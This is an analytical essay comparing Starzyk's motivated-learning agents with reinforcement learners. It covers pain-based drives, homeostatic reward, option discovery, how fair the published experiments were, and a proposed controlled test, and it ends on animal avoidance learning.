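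A more general remedy is commitment, which makes a goal harder for the agent to abandon than to choose. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people have distinct mental states for selecting and pursuing a goal, and that they value things differently in each. While selecting, they weigh costs and benefits carefully. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people set off for one of two equally distant targets and a disruption then moved them closer to the other. Most kept to their original target, although switching would have been quicker.

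This usually lowers people's scores in laboratory tasks. But Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that it can make sense outside the laboratory, where switching takes mental effort and passing temptations can derail a long project. In one study they discuss, people increasingly ignored news about alternative goals as they made progress, but still responded when their own goal lost value. That pattern would be reasonable for a robot too. However, as Gershman notes, an agent that separates choosing a goal from pursuing it may persist with a bad one.

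Knowing how animals choose among their goals would help, but Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025) write in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation* that how the mammalian brain resolves conflicts between motivations "remains mysterious".

### Needs that never win

Under winner-take-all, a need can also go unmet for a long time because another is always stronger. A neglected pain that keeps growing eventually wins, but one that stays at 0.4 while two others keep returning to 0.5 may never win. Curiosity is especially likely to go unmet because its level is fixed and low. Starzyk and colleagues expect it to operate mainly early in development, before the agent has acquired many abstract pains.

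The agent can neglect even a primitive pain. In the harshest 2012 experiment, it neglected its hunger between about steps 190 and 350 while it learned how to renew its supplies, which helped it later. A real robot with a nearly flat battery might run out of power in that time.

One safeguard is to make the agent act on its vital needs early enough. Rohlfshagen and Bryson set the threshold so that an animal starts looking for food while it still has enough energy for the longest possible trip. Their world is 600 pixels square and wraps around at the edges, so the farthest point is about 424 pixels away. At 2 pixels per step, the trip takes 212 steps and uses about 21 units of energy. If the animal has several vital needs, the threshold for each must also cover the time it may spend on the others.

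No selection rule can help an agent that has more to do than time allows. In the 2013 simulations, the opportunistic agent couldn't relieve all its pains when actions took too long.

Minimising the average pain, as Graham and colleagues do, gives weaker needs more influence but can leave one need badly unmet. An agent that does this would prefer pains of 0.9, 0 and 0, which average 0.3, to three pains of 0.4. If the 0.9 comes from low battery charge in a robot that must not stop in the middle of a corridor, its designer would probably prefer the three pains of 0.4.

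## Could an agent that only maximises reward do the same?

Starzyk and colleagues present motivated learning as an extension of reinforcement learning. Their 2012 paper lists what they see as the main differences, shortened here.

| Reinforcement learning | Motivated learning |
| --- | --- |
| Learns one value function, for an external goal | Learns many, one for each internal goal |
| Has measurable rewards, which the agent can optimise | Has internal rewards, which the agent can't optimise |
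| Predictable | Unpredictable |
| The designer sets all objectives | The agent sets its own |
| Maximises reward and is potentially unstable | Solves a minimax problem and is always stable |
| Focuses on the most rewarding goal | Switches attention after accomplishing a goal |
| Learning effort grows greatly with complexity | Learns better in a complex environment |
| Always active | Acts when needed |

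Experiments are needed to tell whether motivated learning copes better with complexity. The other rows compare what each kind of agent can do in principle, and several depend on which reward the designer chooses.

### Is a penalty just a negative reward?

Starzyk and colleagues accept that a reduction in pain can be interpreted as a reward. They still expect different behaviour, because an agent can collect reward indefinitely but stops reducing a pain once that pain falls below the threshold. They cite rats that electrically stimulated their own reward centres instead of eating, until they died, as evidence that reward can be dangerous.

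The minus sign by itself makes little difference. Suppose a designer adds the same constant *c* to the reward at every step of an endless task. With a discount rate γ, the value of any course of action becomes

(*r*₀ + *c*) + γ(*r*₁ + *c*) + γ²(*r*₂ + *c*) + … = old value + *c*(1 + γ + γ² + …) = old value + *c*/(1 − γ).

Adding the same constant to every penalty raises the value of every option by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The office robot receives 0, −1 or −2 depending on its charge, and adding 2 turns these penalties into rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, every value rises by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The night with a stocked shelf goes from −5.3 to 14.7 and the night with a bare shelf from −19 to 1, so the stocked shelf is still better by 13.7.

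Adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does if the agent can end the task early. Suppose a job takes ten steps at −1 each, and the agent can instead quit at once for −5. Without discounting, finishing the job scores −10, so the agent quits. If the designer adds 2 to every step, finishing scores +10 and quitting scores −3, so the agent finishes. The agent receives the constant ten times if it finishes but only once if it quits, so any constant above about 0.56 changes the decision.

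An agent that receives only penalties therefore has a reason to stop early. If the office robot could switch itself off for a single penalty of 5, it would do so even on the night with the stocked shelf, which is worth −5.3. If 2 were added to the reward at every step, it would patrol instead. The agents in the 2012 simulations had no action that ended the task, so this problem couldn't arise.

A constant can also change how quickly an agent learns, even if the best behaviour stays the same. *Exploration Through Introspection* in effect tests this with agents that subtract an estimated probability of pain from their reward. Its "chronic pain" agent receives observations that are equally likely whether or not it is in pain, so its estimate stays at about 0.78 and it effectively subtracts a constant. The agents moved around a small grid where the food changed place every 1,250 steps. Among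 agents otherwise rewarded only for food, the best one with chronic pain spent an average of about 4,140 of its 5,000 steps at the food, compared with about 1,590 for the best one without pain.

The paper attributes the gain to a stronger incentive to explore. If an agent's value estimates start at zero and nearly every step gives a negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't. This may be a practical argument for penalties, but the effect occurs in an ordinary reinforcement learner.

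The argument about stability depends more on whether rewards have an upper limit than on whether they are positive or negative. If no single step can give a reward above *R*, the discounted total can't exceed *R*/(1 − γ). The robot's penalties have a ceiling of 0 and the shifted rewards have a ceiling of 20, so both discounted totals have an upper limit. The rats died because the stimulation was rewarding without meeting any need, and they never had enough of it. A wire that switched off hunger would be just as dangerous to an animal that only minimised pain, since it would have no reason to eat.

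The claim that motivated learning is "always stable" is also too strong. An agent that always acts on its strongest pain can walk back and forth between food and water and end up slightly worse off after each trip. The scarcity term in the 2012 formula has no upper limit either. It is 3 when the agent finds a resource once in eight tries and 10 when the agent finds it about once in a thousand.

### The sum of the pains or the worst one

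Minimising the strongest pain is different from minimising the total. Suppose an agent must choose between two pairs of pains, 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.6. An agent that minimises the total chooses the first pair, because it adds up to 1.0 and the second adds up to 1.2. An agent that minimises the strongest pain chooses the second pair, because its strongest pain is 0.6 rather than 0.9.

However, a designer can make the reward at each step equal to minus the largest pain. A reward-only agent would then receive −0.9 or −0.6, so it would also choose the two pains of 0.6. The two agents in this example differ in which number they optimise, and reinforcement learning can use either.

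With this reward, a reinforcement learner that looks ahead can do better than winner-take-all. In the earlier example, the agent is in a shop with a hunger of 0.5, a lack of food of 0.4 and a lack of money of 0.1. Under winner-take-all, it goes home to eat and then returns to the shop, and its worst pain stays at 0.5 for all 40 steps. If it buys food before going home, its worst pain is 0.5 for 22 steps and 0.3 for the last 18. The first 22 steps are equally bad either way, so a reward-only agent with accurate estimates and any discount rate above zero would buy the food first.

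A designer might instead want the worst moment of the whole night to be as mild as possible. Minimising total pain doesn't guarantee this, because one step at 0.9 adds less to the total than ten at 0.3. But the agent could remember its worst pain so far and, whenever the pain exceeds it, receive a penalty equal to the increase. If the pain runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9, the penalties are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. Without discounting, they add up to 0.9, which is the worst pain of the night.

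Reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a suitable reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) cites recent theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals can't be expressed this way. The paper defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over whole sequences of actions and observations, and such a preference need not come from adding up rewards. But because an agent can calculate the largest pain at every step, a reward can express the goal of minimising the strongest pain.

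### Combining several needs into one reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of bodily needs. Their model has one number for each quantity the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and a set point for each. The drive is a single number that measures how far the body is from all its set points:

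*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the distances of the quantities from their set points, and *n* and *m* are constants.

In this family, the drive is the sum of the deviations when *n* and *m* are both 1, and practically the largest deviation when *n* and *m* are equal and very large. For the same two pairs of pains as before, the drive is as follows.

| Value of *n* and *m* | Pains of 0.9 and 0.1 | Pains of 0.6 and 0.6 |
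| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The preference changes at a value of about 1.6, so an agent can consider more than its worst pain and still choose the more even pair.

The reward is the reduction in drive:

*r* = drive before − drive after.

This has the same form as Starzyk's 2008 rule, in which a comparator subtracts the current pain from the earlier pain. The main difference is that Starzyk's network does this for one pain at a time, whereas Keramati and Gutkin do it for all the needs together.

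They choose *n* > *m* > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one that is also thirsty. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, reducing a food deficit from 3 to 2 lowers the drive from 9 to 4, which gives a reward of 5. Reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of only 1. If the animal also has a water deficit of 3, reducing the food deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of about 2.9 instead of 5.

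Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its future drive as low as possible. Call the initial drive *D*₀ and the later ones *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each drive after *D*₀ appears twice, with opposite signs, and the second time it has an extra factor of γ. For example, *D*₁ contributes −*D*₁ + γ*D*₁, or −(1 − γ)*D*₁. Collecting the terms gives

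*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The agent can't change *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive as long as the discount rate is below 1. The sum of rewards is therefore largest when the second bracket, which is the discounted sum of future drive, is smallest. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the same algebra works for endless paths if the drive stays bounded.

The proof fails if the agent doesn't discount. Suppose the drive starts at 4, and the agent can either go straight to the set point (4, 2, 0) or first let the drive rise to 8 (4, 8, 4, 0). The sums of rewards are as follows.

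| Discount rate | Direct path | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| 0.99 | 3.98 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without discounting (a rate of 1), only the net change in drive counts, so the agent has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount the future. But the problem arises only because they reward changes in drive. If the reward at each step were minus the drive itself, the direct path would score −2 and the detour −12, so the agent would avoid the detour even without discounting.

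Their agent can also act before a need arises, which is the main purpose of an abstract pain. In an experiment published in 1980, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, when the cue came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing. With drive reduction as its only reward, it learned to start warming itself before the ethanol arrived.

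Keramati and Gutkin's model also explains why money can motivate an agent. The psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, influential in the 1940s and 1950s, had trouble explaining this because money doesn't reduce any drive by itself. In the model, money gains value as the agent learns that it leads to things that do. A reward-only agent can therefore learn to value food because it relieves hunger, and then money because it buys food, as a motivated learner does. But if the agent's estimates are accurate, it values money only for the relief it can still expect the money to bring.

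All this holds only if the reward consists entirely of drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus *T* each time the agent eats it. Their simulated agent then ate more and settled above its set point. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the nutritional content of a portion. For example, a bonus of 2 on portions with a nutritional content of 1 raises it by 1. So a constant bonus can change behaviour when it applies to only one action, even though adding the same constant to every step of an endless task would not.

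In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), Berto, Costa and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated robot that needed battery charge, rewarding it for reducing the drive created by this need. In their earlier work with several drives, agents that made long-term decisions balanced their needs, while those that made short-term decisions prioritised one.

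This weakens two rows of the 2012 table. A reward learner doesn't have to stay with one goal, because each meal makes the next less rewarding, and eating beyond the set point brings a negative reward. It also doesn't have to be always active. If moving uses energy and no need is pressing or about to become so, the best action is to stay put. At such times, the motivated learner's curiosity makes it explore until it has little left to learn.

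### How a reward-only agent finds subgoals

Reinforcement learners can also break a long task into parts, usually by using options. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) defines an option as a policy, or way of acting, paired with a condition for stopping. The office robot might have a restocking option that takes it to the basement and back and ends when the packs are on the shelf. The robot chooses the whole trip as if it were a single action.

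Each option has its own reward, so an agent needs separate value estimates to learn it. A reinforcement learner with twenty options may therefore have twenty-one sets of estimates, one for the main task and one for each option. The contrast between one value function and many doesn't apply to such agents.

Finding useful options is the harder problem. Starzyk and colleagues objected that good subgoals are hard to identify in hierarchical reinforcement learning and that its methods have too many settings for a designer to adjust. Researchers have since made progress on both problems.

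A common approach is to look for bottleneck states, which connect parts of the world that have few other links between them. The stairwell is a bottleneck between the office and the basement, so reaching it helps the robot with almost any task in the basement. To find bottlenecks, an agent needs to know something about how states connect, but not which ones bring reward.

In a feudal hierarchy, which goes back to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1993, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy learns to reach them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical low-level reward as minus the distance between the state reached and the subgoal. If the high level sets a position 5 metres away as the subgoal and the robot gets within 1 metre of it, the low-level reward is −1, even if going there was a mistake. Motivated learning similarly gives an internal reward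 for relieving an abstract pain, whether or not the primitive pain falls. But in a feudal hierarchy the high level still learns from the designer's reward, so it can stop setting subgoals that don't increase that reward.

Agents can also learn the options and the main task together. This often produces several options that behave almost identically, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls option collapse. One remedy is to penalise the agent slightly for ending an option, so that each lasts long enough to do something distinct.

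Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, gets its options from the structure of its surroundings. It learns a set of functions that each assign a number to every situation, with the numbers changing as slowly as possible while the agent moves around. In the office, one function might be close to −1 throughout the basement, close to +1 throughout the ground floor, and change quickly only on the stairs. For each function, Wayfarer learns one option that raises the number and one that lowers it. In this example, the two options would take the robot upstairs and downstairs.

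Nobody has to tell the agent about floors or stairs, and the task reward plays no direct part in defining the options. But a clock also changes slowly, and an agent could collect reward for watching it. Wayfarer therefore learns its functions from features that help it work out which action it took, which encourages it to focus on things it can control.

A separate network learns from the task reward when to use each option. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer strongly preferred options shortly after it found a new room, and seemed to replace them with single actions as the room became familiar. In *Private Eye*, after 6% of the training, one option could lead the character to a gun it needed, a journey that takes about 600 correct decisions in a row without options.

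Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten difficult Atari games. They used the same settings throughout, which partly answers the objection about design parameters. After 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was about 2.5 times that of a version without options, and its mean score was about 1.2 times that version's. Neither Wayfarer nor the agents they compared it with got a positive score in *Pitfall!*, so finding good options was not always enough.

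Another method, from *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), detects sudden rises in novelty while the agent explores, works out which few features caused them, and defines a subgoal by those features alone. Many earlier methods in effect define a subgoal as reaching a particular state in every detail. For the office robot, that could mean that a stocked shelf counted only if the lights were on and the chairs were where they had been the first time. A subgoal that depends only on the packs is easier to reach and reuse, and it is closer to Rolf and Asada's idea of a goal as a set of interchangeable states. The method outperformed both agents without a hierarchy and a version that used the whole image.

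*A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* introduces H-GRAIL and tests it in a scenario with a real robot. H-GRAIL discovers goals, learns the skills to achieve them and puts those skills in order when one task depends on another. Its goals come from intrinsic motivations, so it shows that robots can generate their own goals, but not that they can derive them from a fixed penalty.

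### Subtasks that keep the reward in view

Many subtasks of this kind leave out the reward of the main task, which can make the resulting options wasteful. Suppose the robot's subtask is to reach the basement. The stairs take three steps but drain the battery, for a total penalty of 5. The ramp takes five steps, for a total penalty of 2. An option that takes the shortest route uses the stairs, despite the higher penalty.

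Sutton and colleagues proposed reward-respecting subtasks, which keep the original reward and add a bonus that depends on a feature of the state where the option ends. With a bonus of 10 for ending in the basement and no discounting, the ramp scores 8 and the stairs score 5, so the agent learns an option that uses the ramp. They found that such options were much more likely to be useful for planning than several kinds that ignored the reward.

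This idea is part of OaK, short for "options and knowledge", an architecture that Sutton presented in 2025. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes a five-step process that the agent repeats as it learns. For the office robot, it might go as follows:

1. The agent constructs a feature, such as "there are packs on the shelf".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, such as a trip to the basement.
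4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the trip will end and how much reward it will bring on the way.
5. It uses the model to plan, and may decide to make the trip before a weekend when nobody restocks the basement.

The plans can then lead to new features and further subtasks. Sutton said in a lecture that agents must be able to discover abstractions as they go, because the world is too complex for engineers to build them all in beforehand (The Tech, 2026).

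OaK comes close to motivated learning here. Both agents can notice that packs on the shelf are useful and learn how to get them there, although packs are not part of the reward. So reinforcement learners are no longer limited to objectives that their designers listed. But an OaK agent uses the bonus for stocking the shelf only to learn how to make the trip, and it decides whether to make the trip using the original reward.

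OaK is still mostly a plan. Sutton said in 2025 that parts of it depended on better methods for continual learning in neural networks. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which was then at a very early stage.

### What motivated learning adds

Two more rows of the 2012 table look weaker in light of this work. Wayfarer's options show that an agent can maximise internal rewards, even ones that change as it learns. Predictability is a matter of degree for both kinds of agent. A designer can't predict from the reward alone which route an agent will find, and the 2012 motivated learner could develop pains only for things its sensors were built to detect.

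The remaining difference appears when a derived goal stops being useful, as when somebody wires the office robot to the mains. An OaK agent with accurate models could still restock the shelf but would have no reason to, whereas a motivated learner would keep restocking it until its abstract pain faded. A reward-only agent with outdated estimates might also continue for a while, but for that agent this would be a mistake that better estimates would correct.

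This persistence lets a motivated learner prepare for the future without predicting it, because the learner responds to the shortage itself. A reward-only agent needs a long enough horizon and good estimates to see why a bare shelf is bad. The motivated learner also has a reason to look for new sources of a resource while it still has plenty. Starzyk and colleagues argue that this is more likely than pure curiosity to lead to useful discoveries, because the agent looks for things connected to its needs.

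The disadvantage is that an abstract pain depends on how scarce a resource is and how useful it has been, not on its future value. If the robot's last shift were tonight, a bare shelf would cause it as much pain as on any other night. A value function that accounted for the end of the job would give no value to packs for tomorrow.

A designer could try to reduce the whole system to a single reward by treating the bias weights as part of the agent's state and setting the reward to minus the largest pain, including abstract pains. But the agent would then have a reason to control what it learned. An agent with a large store of food might get more reward by never learning what money is for, because it can't feel a lack of money until it has found money useful. The 2012 agent doesn't have this incentive, because it never considers how its actions will change its future pains through learning.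 Motivated learning therefore depends partly on the agent not maximising long-term reward.

Starzyk and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods. Motivated learning would create the goals and switch between them, while reinforcement learning would work out how to achieve each one. The internal reward for relieving the current pain would train the reinforcement learner. Such an agent could use much better methods for planning and acting than the 2012 network had, but it would apply them equally well to an abstract pain whose relief no longer helped relieve the primitive one.

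## Which kind of agent did better in experiments?

In nearly every published comparison, the motivated learner beat the reinforcement learners. But Starzyk wrote or co-wrote all of them, and his group mostly tested their agent in worlds they had designed themselves. The 2012 simulations are the best place to start because that paper describes the worlds and the results in some detail.

### The 2012 simulations

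Starzyk and colleagues compared motivated learning with TD-FALCON, a neural network that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, it corrects its previous estimate using the reward it received and its estimate for the new situation. They chose TD-FALCON because it needed fewer trials than other reinforcement learners. Co-author Ah-Hwee Tan had helped develop it, so the group knew how to use it.

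The first experiment used the small world of food, grocery, bank, office and school, where hunger is the only primitive pain and supplies run down with use. The paper scores both agents by their average hunger, the quantity the reinforcement learner was trying to minimise. The motivated learner needed about half as many steps to learn to control its hunger, and its average hunger was 10 to 100 times lower.

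A rough calculation suggests why this world is hard for an agent rewarded only for being less hungry. Suppose every supply except the school has run out, and the agent picks at random from the 25 pairs of objects and operations. It needs to study, work, withdraw money, buy food and eat, in that order. Each step takes 25 tries on average, so the agent needs about 125 actions to get a meal. It then has to work out which five of those actions mattered. A motivated learner that already has the relevant abstract pains gets feedback five times, because each useful action immediately relieves a shortage.

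The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer. If an 18-level chain had one object and one operation per level, there would be 324 object-operation pairs, and only 18 of the roughly 5,800 random actions needed to get a meal would matter.

The second experiment used chains of 8 and 18 levels. In some cases the reinforcement learner did about as well as the motivated learner early on, but it usually fell behind later. Starzyk and colleagues also tracked how both agents used supplies at three levels of the hierarchy. The reinforcement learner learned to renew supplies at the two lowest levels but used up those at the third without restoring them. By step 2,500, the motivated learner was managing supplies at all three levels.

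Even so, the reinforcement learner's hunger stayed modest, because it could often find what it needed by chance. Starzyk and colleagues concluded that the world was too easy to reveal the weakness, so they designed a harsher one.

### The harsh world

The mild worlds use the formula given earlier, in which the chance of finding a resource after *k* uses is 1/(1 + *k*/*s*). In the harsh world the chance is e^(−*k*/*s*), which falls much faster. In the table below, the constant *s* is again 10. The table also includes the bias, which is the part of an abstract pain that reflects scarcity.

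| Uses since renewal | Chance of finding it, mild | Chance, harsh | Bias, mild | Bias, harsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 25% | 5% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.7% | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.005% | 3.5 | 14.4 |

After 100 uses, an agent in the mild world still finds the resource about once in 11 tries. In the harsh world it would need about 22,000 tries, so it can't rely on luck.

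The reinforcement learner exhausted its base resources after about 1,100 steps and couldn't replenish them. From then on its pain grew almost linearly. The motivated learner discovered how all the resources depended on each other and kept its pains under control.

Between about steps 190 and 350, however, the reinforcement learner had much lower primitive pain than the motivated learner, which was neglecting its hunger to deal with its abstract pains.

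The table may explain why this happened in the harsh world, where the bias rises by the same amount with every use. In the mild world, each use raises the bias by less than the one before. With a bias weight of 0.5, the pain of lacking food after 30 uses would be 1.0 in the mild world and about 2.2 in the harsh one. Hunger is therefore more likely to lose the competition when supplies decline quickly.

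The result depends on when the experiment ends. If it had ended at step 350, the reinforcement learner would have looked like the better agent for the previous 160 steps. Both agents could also continue however hungry they became, so neglecting hunger only temporarily worsened the motivated learner's score. If agents could starve, the same strategy might have ended the run.

### Other comparisons by the same group

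Two earlier papers set up similar comparisons. In *Motivated learning as an extension of reinforcement learning*, Starzyk, Raif and Tan (2010) built a single framework for running both motivated learning and Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. They planned to combine the two approaches and then test motivated learning on typical reinforcement learning benchmarks, which have many more states and actions.

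*Water resource planning and management using motivated machine learning* (Starzyk, 2010) describes a contest in which resources and actions become available in stages. The probability of finding a resource falls exponentially with use, as in the harsh 2012 environment. According to the paper, the best strategy is to learn about the environment while it is still simple. This favours an agent that prepares for shortages, as a motivated learner does.

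In the 2013 simulations, the motivated learner failed when resources were too sparse or too plentiful. Starzyk and colleagues write that their agent outperforms any reinforcement learning agent when the quantities are adjusted to avoid both problems. But their paper includes results only for the motivated learner, so it doesn't support that claim.

In 2012, the group criticised TD-FALCON, the reinforcement learner, saying it had no reason to explore because it could survive in the mild world without learning more. Their own agent stopped learning for much the same reason in 2013, when resources were plentiful.

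Graham and colleagues reported several comparisons with well-known reinforcement learning algorithms in 2014, after changing how the agent calculates its pains and selects actions. In *A comparative study between motivated learning and reinforcement learning*, Graham, Starzyk and colleagues (2015) developed a "black box" scenario for comparing how efficiently agents learn. They reported that motivated learning outperformed every reinforcement learner they tried "in the selected category of problems", a more careful claim than the one from 2013. *Needs, Pains, and Motivations in Autonomous Agents* (2017) reports that motivated learning also outperformed several reinforcement learners in a changing test scenario.

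*Motivated agent with semantic memory* (Starzyk, Kowalik and Horzyk, 2023) represents the environment as a graph, partly to make comparison with reinforcement learning easier. Agents with a semantic memory used resources more effectively than agents without one. The paper also reports that the motivated agent had advantages over reinforcement learners in an extensive comparison. But the memory gives the agent extra knowledge of its environment, so any advantage over a reinforcement learner without that knowledge could come from the memory instead of the motivations.

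### Were the tests fair?

The results show that motivated learning can work well in worlds where supplies run down and depend on each other, but they are much weaker evidence that derived goals are the reason.

The agents may not have had the same information. The motivated learner calculates its abstract pains from the estimated probability of finding each resource, and this probability also determines how the simulated world behaves. The 2012 paper doesn't explain how the agent gets its estimates, or whether TD-FALCON received them too.

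A reinforcement learner depends heavily on being able to see how low each supply is. If it can, the rules it faces never change, and it can learn that a low supply leads to hunger later. If it can see only whether food is there at the moment, looking for food works well for a while and then gradually stops working for no reason it can see. A poor result could therefore be due to a missing input rather than the lack of a goal.

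The motivated learner's blocking neurons may have given it another advantage. The paper doesn't report whether TD-FALCON had an equivalent, and without one it would have wasted steps on impossible actions.

The built-in pain centres are a bigger advantage. In the five-level world, every sensory input is a link in the chain that leads to food, so none of the agent's possible pains is a distraction. In effect, the designer has already divided a long problem into short ones and provided a way to tell when each is solved.

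This division works because renewing each resource takes only one action. If it took ten, with no visible progress until the last, the motivated learner would face the same delayed-feedback problem within each link.

It is also hard to judge how well the group tuned the baseline, because the 2012 paper doesn't give TD-FALCON's discount rate or exploration settings. Tan's involvement makes a careless implementation less likely, but a low discount rate alone could make a reinforcement learner ignore a shortage that will lead to a penalty fifty steps later. The paper doesn't report how many times the group ran each simulation or how much the results varied. Starzyk and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that many more simulations could test it.

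In the 2012 paper's experiments, the only change was that supplies ran down; the rules for renewing them stayed the same. The paper says that if new technology made a resource obsolete, the agent would drop the old goal and learn a new solution, but the experiments did not test this.

No group without Starzyk appears to have repeated any of these comparisons. The closest outside work, *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations* (Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues, 2014), uses a different method. A real robot in a laboratory with people and objects learned to keep its wellbeing as high as possible, using a form of Q-learning that reduces the set of states and accounts for the collateral effects of actions. This shows that researchers can combine motivations with reinforcement learning on a physical robot, but it doesn't test whether abstract pains help.

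### Stronger opponents

An agent's success against one reinforcement learner is little evidence that it would beat others, particularly in a changing environment. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity* (2022) tested two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, on tasks whose rewards changed over time. PPO directly adjusts how it acts, while DQN learns the values of actions and repeatedly trains on stored experiences. PPO recovered from gradual shifts in the rewards, while DQN failed completely. PPO also recovered better from abrupt changes.

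The paper attributes most of DQN's trouble to unsystematic exploration and how it manages stored experiences. DQN became much more stable when the researchers adjusted both using advance knowledge of when changes would happen. A comparison with DQN alone could therefore make reinforcement learning look unable to cope with change, even though much of the problem lay in parts that a designer can replace.

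Planning can help too. Mihucz (2022) compared Q-learning with agents that plan with a model, in a small world where the reward kept changing. In the runs without a bonus for visiting new states, all the planning agents did significantly better than Q-learning. Planning with options alone worked better than planning with options and single actions together. Mihucz supplied the agents with options that were already optimal or nearly so, so the result doesn't account for the work of finding them.

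In the 2012 contest, the motivated learner did something like planning when it worked backwards from a blocked action to the resources it needed, while TD-FALCON chose its actions from value estimates. An agent with a model of the world would be a closer match for the motivated learner. If that agent could see the supplies, it might predict a shortage without needing a separate pain signal for it.

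Reinforcement learners have also improved since these comparisons. Wayfarer and H-GRAIL can handle long chains of dependent steps, which TD-FALCON had trouble with, although neither derives its goals from hunger or battery charge. The 2012 results are therefore best read as a comparison with one reinforcement learner of that period.

### How to test derived goals on their own

A better experiment would keep the learner the same and change only its motivations. This has precedents. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, noted that few studies compared different value systems for robots, and proposed a neural network architecture that could combine different value systems with reinforcement learning. Humphrys, in *The House Robot problem*, applied Q-learning to a simulated house robot with several conflicting goals, none of which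 it could satisfy completely.

A recent paper, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation*, compared two versions of a learner that differed only in whether they had a motivational signal. Both ran from the same random seed. The version without the signal explored more, but by episode 1,200 both took direct, collision-free routes to the goal. The paper concludes that the signal speeds up learning, though one seed is not much evidence.

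For motivated learning, a researcher could give the same reinforcement learner four different combinations of inputs and penalties.

| Agent | What it can see | What it finds painful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Objects currently available | Hunger |
| Informed | Also supply levels and blocked actions | Hunger |
| Indiscriminate | Same as the informed agent | Hunger and every shortage, with equal fixed weights |
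| Motivated | Same as the informed agent | Hunger and shortages, with weights it learns |

In each case, the strongest pain would set the current goal, and the learner would receive a reward for relieving it. If the informed agent did much better than the basic one, the missing information would explain at least part of the earlier results. If the indiscriminate agent did better still, that would show the value of frequent feedback from built-in pains. Only the difference between the indiscriminate and motivated agents would show whether deriving the goals from experience helps.

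In the five-level world, that last difference might be zero or even negative. Every resource there is useful, so an agent that cared about all of them from the start would be right to do so and wouldn't spend time learning their importance.

The test world therefore also needs resources that run down on their own but never help relieve hunger. Suppose each supply needs one restocking action every ten steps. Maintaining five useful supplies then takes half of the agent's time, and maintaining ten takes all of it. With five useful supplies and twenty useless ones, the indiscriminate agent would need 2.5 actions per step to keep up. The motivated agent should leave the useless supplies alone, because its weights for them would stay close to zero.

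The researcher could change a rule halfway through so that money no longer buys food but something else does. This would test the 2012 paper's claim that the agent drops obsolete goals. The informed agent might adapt faster because it has no old abstract pains to lose.

The researcher should tune all four agents equally and run each one from many random seeds. A planning agent that feels only hunger but can see the supplies would also be worth adding. The results should include average and worst hunger at several points in the run, because in 2012 the reinforcement learner was ahead at step 300 but had run out of resources by about step 1,100.

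## How do animals learn to pursue safety?

Animals also start out with negative signals they can't redefine. Psychologists have spent about a century studying what animals learn from one of these signals, the pain of an electric shock. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone in one half of a box. A few seconds later it gets a shock through the floor, unless it has crossed to the other half. In the first trials, the rat crosses only after the shock has started. Psychologists call this escape, and it is easy to explain because crossing stops the pain. With practice, the rat crosses as soon as it hears the tone, so it gets no shock. This is called avoidance, and it puzzled psychologists because nothing obvious rewards the rat for crossing.

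The absence of a shock is an odd sort of reward because, as Lloyd and Dayan (2016) point out in *Safety out of control*, aversive events are absent nearly all the time. A rat that sits still in its home cage gets no shock, but that doesn't teach it to sit still.

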